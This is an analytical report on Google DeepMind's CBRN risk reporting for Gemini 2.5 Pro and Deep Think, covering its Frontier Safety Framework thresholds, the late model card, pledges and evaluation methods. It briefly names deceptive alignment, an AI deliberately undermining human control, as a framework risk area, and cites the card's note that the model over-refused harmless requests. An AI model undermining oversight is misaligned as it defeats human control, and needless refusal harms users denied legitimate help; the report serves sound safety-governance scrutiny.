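# How Google DeepMind Reported Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risk in the Gemini 2.5 Model Cards

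## What Google's framework measures and what a model card reports

Gemini 2.5 is a family of AI models that Google released in 2025. Google DeepMind, the division that builds them, tests its strongest models for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Some of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google publishes the results in documents called model cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the company's danger threshold for CBRN weapons, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that works through several hypotheses in parallel, had set off an early warning, and Google wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

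To read either finding correctly, one needs to know what a model card is for and how Google defines the threshold.

### Model cards and technical reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, called a model card. Eight of the nine researchers who wrote it had Google addresses. They were responding to companies that deployed systems such as face recognition and learned only afterwards that they failed for some groups of people. The card was to have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. One of the paper's two worked examples was a card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. It showed that the classifier's "smiling" labels were wrong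 much more often for older men than for other groups.

The proposal does not mention weapons. Its section on ethical considerations includes prompts about human life and especially fraught uses, but the card is mainly a record of how well a model works and for whom. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they recommended other checks beside it, including third-party audits. This warning matters more for CBRN risk than for smile detection, because anyone can rerun a smile classifier on public photographs, while Google withholds the details of its CBRN threat models to prevent misuse.

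Google's model cards have outgrown the original format. The first card for 2.5 Pro was seven pages long, its May 2025 update was seventeen and the Deep Think card was twenty. Google's cards cover a model's known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. Google also publishes one technical report per model family, after the models become generally available. It likens this report to an academic paper, and the report covers the family in more depth than the cards do. A company spokesperson told Fortune that the more complete safety report would also come once per family. Until those reports are published, the card is the main public record.

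In the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences", with one coming soon. By 9 May it had updated the card, removing that sentence and adding the evaluation results. Google mentioned in the updated card that outside groups test its models for CBRN risk, but it gave only its internal results there and described the outside testing in the technical report for the model family.

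Google also revises cards in place. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page gives a single date for the 2.5 Pro card, 27 June 2025, and lists no earlier editions. Any statement about what the Gemini 2.5 Pro card contained therefore needs to include the date of the version it describes.

### Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework

The danger threshold comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Google DeepMind lists four versions: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Every card for 2.5 Pro and Deep Think appeared while version 2.0 was in force.

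Version 2.0 covers four risk areas. Three concern misuse by people: CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research to a destabilising pace. The fourth, deceptive alignment, is the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and Google labelled its approach there exploratory. (Version 3 added harmful manipulation, as Google notes in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).)

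In each area, Google sets one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Because a CCL describes a model without safeguards, a company can sell a model that has reached one and still argue that the product is safe, provided its safeguards work. Google says that it chose the levels conservatively and that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

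### CBRN Uplift Level 1

Version 2.0 has a single CCL for CBRN, Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and that help produces "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Deciding whether a model meets this definition requires judgement about nearly every phrase in it.

Google does not define "low-resourced actor" by budget, group size or training. The phrase clearly excludes states and well-funded programmes, and Google says elsewhere in the framework that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal a model. Version 1.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) had two biological thresholds, one for helping a non-expert develop known biological threats and another for helping someone with a PhD or more develop novel ones. Version 2.0 covered all of CBRN but had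 no separate level for experts. A Gemini 2.5 card that reports "CCL not reached" therefore does not show how much the model would help a trained virologist with a laboratory.

"Dual-use scientific protocols" are laboratory procedures useful for both legitimate research and weapons work. Safeguards are hard to design partly because a student and an attacker can ask the same question about these procedures.

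Google's framework does not quantify "significantly" or "substantial" for CBRN, so somebody has to decide how much help qualifies. The framework is more exact in other areas. Its cyber uplift level requires attackers' costs to fall by a factor of ten or more, and its level for AI research gives a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. "Mass casualty event" has no number either, though a footnote gives the use of a self-replicating agent, such as a contagious pathogen, as an example.

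In the same footnote, Google measures the increase against "a counterfactual of not using generative AI systems", meaning a person with search engines, textbooks and papers but no chatbot. This baseline is strict because the uplift Google has to count is not reduced if a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help. For the cyber uplift level, Google instead compares against the AI tools of 2024. Google does consider other companies' models when it sets security levels. It may relax its recommendation if a model can do little that widely available models cannot, and those models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

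Google applies the definition by looking for bottleneck steps, the difficult steps without which an attack cannot succeed. The Deep Think card describes how internal and outside experts write out routes to an attack, identify these steps, and assess whether a model can get someone past a step where they would otherwise be stuck. A model can explain the surrounding science well without reaching the CCL.

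### The alert threshold and the safety buffer

Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. Each evaluation has an alert threshold below the CCL. A model can therefore be below the alert threshold, between the threshold and the CCL, or at or above the CCL.

When a model is below the alert threshold, the tests have found no sign that it is close to the CCL. Google concludes that the model has not reached the CCL and that models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach it either.

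Reaching the alert threshold is a warning that a model may have the dangerous ability, but does not show that it does. Google then has to examine the model more closely. It may conclude that the model has not reached the CCL, or the examination may remain unfinished. In the May card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached the CCL. Google's closer examination of Deep Think's CBRN result remained unfinished.

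At the CCL, Google has concluded that the model has the ability in question when its safeguards are off.

The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the CCL. It exists because Google tests its models at intervals and keeps developing them in between. Suppose, for example, that dangerous ability could be scored from 0 to 100, with the alert threshold at 60 and the CCL at 80, and that Google ran full tests every January and July.

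| Month (invented) | Event | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Full test of model A | 45 | Below the alert threshold |
| April | Release of model B without a full test | Unknown | Presumed below the CCL |
| July | Full test of model C | 66 | At the alert threshold; CCL not reached |
| January | Full test of model D | 83 | At the CCL |

The buffer matters in the April row because nobody has tested model B in full. Model A was below 60 and the company expects no model to gain more than 20 points in half a year, so it presumes model B is below 80. In general, if *a* is the alert threshold, *c* the CCL and *g* the largest gain between two rounds of tests, the presumption holds when *a* + *g* ≤ *c*. If a new training method had lifted model B by 40 points, to 85, the company would have had a model past the CCL on the market for three months without knowing it.

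Real CBRN testing has no single scale like this, and much of the result depends on expert judgement. Google says its alert thresholds are "significantly below" the CCLs but does not give the size of the CBRN buffer, so outsiders cannot check the inequality.

### The continuity assumption

Google calls the belief that *g* stays small "approximate continuity". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper to which the cards refer on this point, defines it as the assumption that general AI abilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, and that broad measures of AI ability have not shown them so far. Narrow skills do sometimes jump, but they consider this tolerable if the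 jumps are modest, infrequent and confined to one skill, because a complicated attack needs many skills and the skills that have not improved will limit it. They consider a sudden improvement from a new training technique unlikely but possible.

Shah and colleagues explicitly make no assumption about progress per month or per year, because AI may come to speed up its own development. If the inputs grow faster, abilities can climb quickly in calendar time without breaking their assumption about progress relative to inputs. The buffer then holds only if testing keeps pace with the inputs. Google DeepMind designed version 1.0 to do this, aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. When Google launched the framework, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised in *Introducing the Frontier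 Safety Framework* that tests would be frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a CCL. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind committed only to testing "regularly" and whenever a model might show an exceptional gain. It also said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outran the buffer.

Google's confidence in the inference shifted slightly over 2025. In the May card, Google wrote that when a model stays below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. In the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, Google wrote that such models are "unlikely to reach" the CCL. The second wording is better because a result below the alert threshold is direct evidence about the model Google tested, but only a basis for predicting what the others can do.

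### What an alert and a CCL required

After an alert, version 2.0 required Google to assess how close the model was to the CCL and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. Google then had to use this assessment to draw up a response plan, which one or more internal bodies, such as the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, would review and approve. For a model still far from the CCL, the plan might consist of extra testing. Where available safeguards might not be enough, it "may involve" a halt to deployment or further development. Version 1.0 was firmer on this point. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right safeguards were ready, Google would either pause or add further protocols to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected.

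If a model reached a misuse CCL, such as CBRN Uplift Level 1, Google had to develop safeguards against misuse, test how well they held up, and write a safety case. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of version 2.0, describes a safety case as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release, and Google would keep revising it afterwards based on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) and new threat research. The procedure did not require an outside reviewer. It also applied only to "general availability", which a footnote limits to public releases meant for production use and without significant restrictions. On that wording, an experimental or restricted release could come before the review.

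Google put safeguards and a safety case in place for Deep Think while it was still uncertain whether the model had reached the CCL, which was more than an alert alone required.

The framework also recommends how securely a company should guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because someone who steals them can remove most safeguards. For CBRN Uplift Level 1, it recommends security in line with level 2 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which is lower than the levels 3 and 4 it recommends for the AI research CCLs. Google reasons that a leak could do great damage, but that the low-resourced actors in question are unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. Google presents these levels as advice to the whole industry and states that its own adherence to the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

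### What Google promised to disclose

Under version 2.0, if Google judged that a model had reached a CCL and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it would "aim to share information" with the appropriate government authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. The information might include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality. Google might also consider telling other outside organisations. Version 2.0 contains no promise to publish test results.

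An alert alone does not meet that test, and neither does reaching a CCL if Google considers its safeguards sufficient. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it was exploring policies for notifying relevant bodies much earlier, when a model met the evaluation thresholds. Under version 2.0, Google could in principle have found that a model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, approved its own safety case and released the model without telling anyone outside the company.

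The argument for publishing relied on other commitments, including Google's own statements about what its model cards and reports would contain. In April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to users but had no published model card, Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have violated safety promises it had made to the US government and international bodies.

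## March and April 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is released before its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it 22 days later, on 16 April. In the meantime, Google gave the public no test results from which to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the card did not include any either.

### An "experimental" release

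In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent AI model*, Google called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The model had entered LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, in first place. Google described the model's reasoning, coding and the amount of text it could handle, but not its safety. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement.

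On the day of its release, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers through AI Studio and to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid version of its chatbot. By the end of March, it had opened the model to all Gemini users, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions and quoted a Google post saying the company wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

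On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The spokesperson mentioned internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which Google uses when deciding whether to release a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later.

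On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. According to TIME, she said that Google makes such releases in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model and then, at the production launch, publishes a card covering the safety tests it has already run. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework similarly required an approved safety case only before general availability.

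This explanation is less convincing because the release did not stay limited. By 3 April, anyone with a free Gemini account could use the model. The production launch was also of the same model. The card of 16 April was for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but Google explained in a footnote to the May edition that this was the experimental model of 25 March under another name. The public had therefore been using the model for three weeks before Google published its card.

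### The card of 16 April

Press accounts disagree about the card's length. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, and TIME counted eight. The file has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME probably included the cover. Kahn and Nolan may have left out the seventh page because it has little more than a short list of safeguards.

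The first two pages of the model card covered the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, training data, hardware and software. The next two gave benchmark results, and the last three covered intended uses, limitations and safety.

The only safety figures came from five automated tests, and Google reported each result only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an earlier model. For example, violations of Google's content policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points for text and 4.2 points for images. Google did not give the rates themselves, so readers could not tell how often the model's output still violated the policies. The figures also depended heavily on how Google measured them. When Google recalculated them with improved tests for the May edition, the same model's improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and its improvement on following instructions safely shrank from 12.6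 points to 4.3. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures directly.

Google named two known safety limitations in the model card. The model refused too many harmless requests, and its refusals could sound "preachy". The card does not mention CBRN weapons. It lists six general safeguards, such as filtering the training data, but none specific to weapons.

Google mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework in one bullet of the card's list of evaluation types. It wrote that the testing included framework evaluations, but not which CCLs it had tested for or what it had found. The copy saved on 19 April, which is dated 16 April, includes this bullet, although TechCrunch reportedly wrote that the card did not mention the framework at all. Google revises its cards in place, so it could in principle have added the bullet between those dates.

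The model card does not mention testers from outside the company. Google wrote that the people who ran the assurance evaluations "sit outside of the model development team", but that describes colleagues in another department.

### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within this scope, including "the safety evaluations conducted" and covering dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. They also promised to draw on independent experts in red-teaming and to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological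 risks.

In Google's own benchmark table, Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one software engineering test (63.8% against 70.3%) but led on most of the others, so Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak to be covered. Nolan and Kahn judged that it was "almost certainly" in scope. They also noted that Google had agreed to follow an October 2023 G7 code of conduct, which contains a similar promise to report on capabilities and limitations.

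The later dispute was mostly about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Google, accepted at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024. TIME and Fortune both mistakenly placed the summit in February of that year.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI governance documents, contains four relevant promises. The companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities". In paragraph I, they agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VII, they promised "public transparency" about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In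 paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outside groups took part in assessing risks. A company that used no outside testers would still have to say so to keep this last promise.

### Whether a late report broke the promises

Within days of the launch, Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It was particularly concerned about biological weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build them. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, and without a model card nobody outside the company could tell whether it was also more dangerous. Better benchmark scores are a good reason to want the results of tests that could show whether a model can get someone past a bottleneck step, which the benchmarks themselves do not show.

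Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager documentation" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan report that he offered two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by 16 April, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model reached all users.

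The public record does not show which was right. In the April card, Google included the framework evaluations among those it said took place "prior to release". In the May edition, it dropped those words and moved the framework tests into their own section, where it added that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The change may only be tidying, but it is also what one would expect if Google had released 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and completed the new tests afterwards. The safety buffer exists to permit this, but version 2.0 of the framework also called for fresh tests when a model might show an exceptional gain, and Google had advertised 2.5 as "a big leap over 2.0" in coding. Google gave no dates for its CBRN tests in either edition.

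Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The wording of the pledges gives Google some support. The companies promised to publish reports on their releases, but neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. Read literally, the pledges allow a report to come three weeks or three months after a release. There is also a practical case for allowing a short gap, because requiring same-day publication might lead staff to rush the tests.

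But the literal reading fits the purpose of the promise badly. The White House's stated reason for the reports is that users should understand the abilities and limits of the systems they use, and Google's users went without that information for three weeks. The introduction to the same document also comes close to setting a deadline. It describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and includes outside testing and publication of the results in that duty. This is a statement of principle, not one of the numbered commitments, so it is weak evidence of a deadline. Still, if there were no time limit, a company could keep describing its report as forthcoming and never break the promise.

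The complaint was about missing results as well as lateness. The companies had promised that the reports would include their safety evaluations, but Google disclosed no results on 16 April, though it acknowledged running framework evaluations. It could have cited the exception for information too dangerous to publish, but on 28 April it added results that put the model below every CCL, which shows that it could disclose at least a summary.

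Google's position was weakest on outside testing. Nolan and Kahn had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart, both government bodies that test advanced models, had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models, but it did not answer the question in its statement or in the first model card. In the 28 April update, Google mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them.

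Other companies also fell short. OpenAI had released a tool called Deep Research in February without a safety report and, according to TIME, published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI also declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing on its safety by late August.

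### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, kept the dispute going through the summer. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing late and omitting outside testing from the first card. It also accused Google of breaking paragraph VIII outright by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. The group called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people to attend.

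Sixty UK parliamentarians criticised the release on 29 August 2025 in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They called it "a troubling breach of trust" and rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. The signatories came from Westminster and the devolved parliaments and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The published list later grew to 63.

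The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment and to publish a timeline for safety reports on all its future models. They also asked it to state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups had tested the model and when. The request for a timeline was modest, since Google could have met it by promising a report within a month of each release. The original pledges had set no deadline.

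The letter is somewhat unfair to Google. The signatories wrote that a minimal card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days, and they did not mention that Google had since published CCL results and a technical report. Their complaint about outside testing is better supported, because by PauseAI's account none of the reports up to June had named the testers or stated whether governments took part.

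Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's statement that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks", some of them carried out by AISI and other outside testers. Google also gave TIME the names it had withheld since April, saying it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said that AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

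So the British government's testers could not have influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. This does not clearly breach the Seoul text, which asks for outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and refers to a company's home government, which for Google is the US government. TIME's account of the reply mentions no American agency. It also does not specify when the three named organisations had access to the model or whether any of them tested it for CBRN risk.

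The parliamentarians had no law they could use to compel an answer. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, reports emerged in February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to stay closer to the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

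## April to June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is reported below the CBRN threshold

Google first published a CBRN result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 28 April 2025, 34 days after it released the model. The result appeared in a new section of the existing model card, not in the separate report that Google had promised on 16 April. According to the section, the model had reached neither CBRN Uplift Level 1 nor the alert threshold below it. The date of the update comes from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

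Google repeated this finding in the 9 May card, the 17 June technical report and the 27 June card. In the May card, Google labelled its additions as updates for a newer version of the model, so the rest of the framework section probably dates from 28 April and describes the model released in March.

The CBRN text in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* is almost identical to that in the May card, but Google changed its explanation for testing the model. In May it stressed its confidence from testing Gemini 2.0. In June it wrote that it had run its full set of tests because 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. Both explanations can be true, but the June one is closer to the framework's rule on exceptional gains.

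### The multiple-choice tests

Google published scores on six multiple-choice tests written by outside organisations. One, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory protocols. Google used a format with one correct answer per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio's recommended format is much harder, because the model has to identify every correct answer. The early version also had slightly different questions, so Google's score is not comparable with scores on the final test.

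Three more tests came from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, Cloning Scenarios covers multi-step work with pieces of DNA, and SeqQA covers DNA and protein sequences. The other two tests were the biology and chemistry parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions cover knowledge related to weapons work but leave out the most dangerous details.

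Google ran each test 100 times, shuffled the answer choices, and reported the average. If *s*₁ is the share of questions the model got right in the first run, *s*₂ the share in the second, and so on, the reported score is

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀₀) / 100.

Shuffling matters because a language model may favour an answer based on its position in the list. A model that always chose the first of four options would score 100% on a test whose correct answers all came first, but about 25% after shuffling. Averaging also reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers. The method precisely measures how the model does on these questions, but not whether they are the right questions to ask.

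Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all six tests. Google described the differences as statistically significant but did not give human experts' scores for comparison.

Google argues for using such tests because the knowledge they cover is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be able to help an attacker. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that the model is dangerous, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The scores of 2.5 Pro were therefore less reassuring than those of any earlier Gemini model, and Google needed other evidence to conclude that the model was below the CCL.

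These automatically graded tests with fixed answers nevertheless made up about 80% of the biological risk evaluations Google DeepMind published, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, warns that such tests saturate quickly, meaning models soon score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

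### The open-ended questions

The other evidence came from open-ended questions. Google divided a long route to an attack into separate steps and asked the model about them. Some were questions a non-expert might ask, while others would need a PhD and many years of experience to pose or answer correctly. The scenarios varied in the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm. Specialists in each field judged how accurate, complete and usable the answers were.

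Google gave 2.5 Pro the same prompts as earlier models and found that its answers were often more detailed and accurate. Some answers in particular fields were "technically precise and potentially actionable". But the specialists found that the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

This method is closer to measuring the capability the CCL describes, because it tests whether the model can help with the parts of an attack that stop most people. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because Google did not publish the number of questions or specialists, any grades, or an example of an answer that would have counted as getting someone past a bottleneck.

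The open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google wrote that it did not "currently" run them for chemical risks, though its outside testers did cover chemistry. Its only published internal result for chemistry was therefore one multiple-choice score, and by Google's own argument, a good score on such a test cannot establish whether a model is dangerous.

| Area | Published multiple-choice scores | Internal open-ended questions | Outside testing |
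|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Five | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical | One | No | Yes |
| Radiological | None | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | None | Yes | Yes |

### Why Google concluded that the model was below the CCL

Google acknowledged in the card that Gemini 2.5 Pro might lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages of some routes to an attack. It also wrote that the model gave "incremental uplift" over an ordinary search of open sources, because it gathered scattered procedures and filled in gaps. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

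This reason does not quite match the definition of the CCL, which depends on whether the model substantially increases someone's ability to cause mass casualties, not on how reliably it helps. Suppose an attack has four bottleneck steps, and a person without AI has a one in ten chance of getting past each. If the steps are independent, that person succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a model raises the chance at each step to one in two, its help is still far from consistent, and the person fails about 94% of the time. But the chance of success is now one in 16, which is 625 times higher than before.

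These numbers are invented, and real attacks are more complicated. Consistency matters because a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer may waste months on it. But the example shows that inconsistent help can still produce a large increase, so Google's reason alone does not show that the increase was small. Google also called the uplift "incremental", which addresses its size more directly, but gave no measurement to support this.

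Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes the related criticism that Google did not say what result would have changed its conclusion and shared detailed results only in the form of six multiple-choice scores. Google introduced its CBRN finding with the words "Based on qualitative assessment", so the conclusion depended mainly on the open-ended questions, whose results readers could not examine in detail.

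Google also wrote that many of the ideas and answers it saw from 2.5 Pro were already available from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. This comparison helps show how much risk the new release added, but the framework's baseline is no AI at all, so any help that 2.0 already gave counts towards the total for 2.5. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, called the comparison a "troubling" sign because it risks "frog boiling", in which each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last while the scores keep rising. That risk would be lower if Google also published each model's distance from a fixed threshold.

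### What the outside testers found

Google did not explain why it left the outside groups' CBRN findings out of the May card. It summarised them in June, in a separate section of *Gemini 2.5*.

One group tested chemical and biological risks through role play. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics acted as attackers with a defined mission, limited resources and a deadline, and used the model to help write a plan. The plan was graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The group found that the model often gave accurate information about experiments and problem solving, but that its steps were "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor".

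This exercise tested whether a team can combine many answers into a workable plan, which tests using separate questions can miss. However, it used specialists, while the CCL concerns low-resourced actors. Specialists may be better than novices at getting useful answers from the model, which would make their failure more reassuring. But they may also gain less from the model, because they already know much of the information it can provide.

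Another group examined radiological and nuclear risks, first with single questions covering every step toward an attack and then with longer conversations on high-risk topics. It judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Google noted that this work did not measure uplift, so it could not directly show whether the model met the CCL's definition.

Both findings support Google's conclusion, and they came from groups that chose their own methods. The groups had several weeks of access through AI Studio, could turn off the same safety filters as any other user of that service, and were paid for their time. But Google published only short summaries of their findings, with no names, scores or transcripts. The groups tested the 6 May version, which Google released six weeks after the first public version and later replaced. Google stated that they did not test the final model.

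### The version that Google did not retest

Google announced the 6 May version in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), which described it as better at coding. Google did not run its internal CBRN tests on this version, and the results table in the May card lists its CBRN entry as "N/A". Google reasoned that the May version was unlikely to reach a CCL because the March version had not reached an alert threshold.

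The safety buffer exists for this purpose, and the inference was fairly strong here. The two versions were only six weeks apart, and the May version was no better at general science. Its score fell from 84.0% to 83.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 18.8% to 17.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its main gains were in coding. These results cannot rule out a jump in a narrow laboratory skill, but there is no sign of one in them. The outside groups later examined this version for CBRN risk too, and Google reported nothing alarming from their work.

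The record is less clear for the next version, dated 5 June. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, advertised it as better at science in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Google announced it as the stable release later that month in a post for developers, also titled *Gemini 2.5*. In the technical report, Google described its results as covering Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-05" in one place and "up to version 06-17" in another. The second label probably refers to the same model by its June release date.

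Neither label shows which version was tested for CBRN risk. Google published new cybersecurity scores, so it had evidently rerun some of those tests. It said its deceptive alignment tests used the March version. For CBRN, it named no version and reused its earlier text. It may have repeated the tests and found the same result, or carried the March result forward. If so, the inference was weaker than in May, because the model was newer and, according to Google, better at science.

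Reed and colleagues found that the report Google released on 27 June contained the same six tests and still compared the results only with earlier Gemini models.

### The cybersecurity alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, and Google judged that revisions in the next few months could produce a model that reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself. It announced a response plan to test models' cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

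Google retested the 6 May version on some of its cyber challenges but did not retest it for CBRN. That version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, the same number as the March version. The figure had risen to 6 of 12 by the time of the technical report. Google called this "surprisingly high aptitude" but still concluded that the model was below the CCL.

Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of its attempts. In the June results, 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while the other Gemini models had 10 to 30. Some of its lead over them may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

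### How a scoring rule changed a result

A correction elsewhere in the card shows how much results can depend on how repeated attempts are handled. Google used RE-Bench, the evaluation group METR's test of machine learning research, to measure whether its models could speed up AI development. It ran five of the seven challenges, leaving out the two that need internet access. On each, a score of 0 means the model did no better than the weak solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a good solution written by a person.

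Google first reported a score of about 0.15, according to Stein-Perlman. By 9 May, Google had recalculated it with METR's method and reported 0.73. The first score was based on only one attempt at each challenge, while METR's method uses the best of several.

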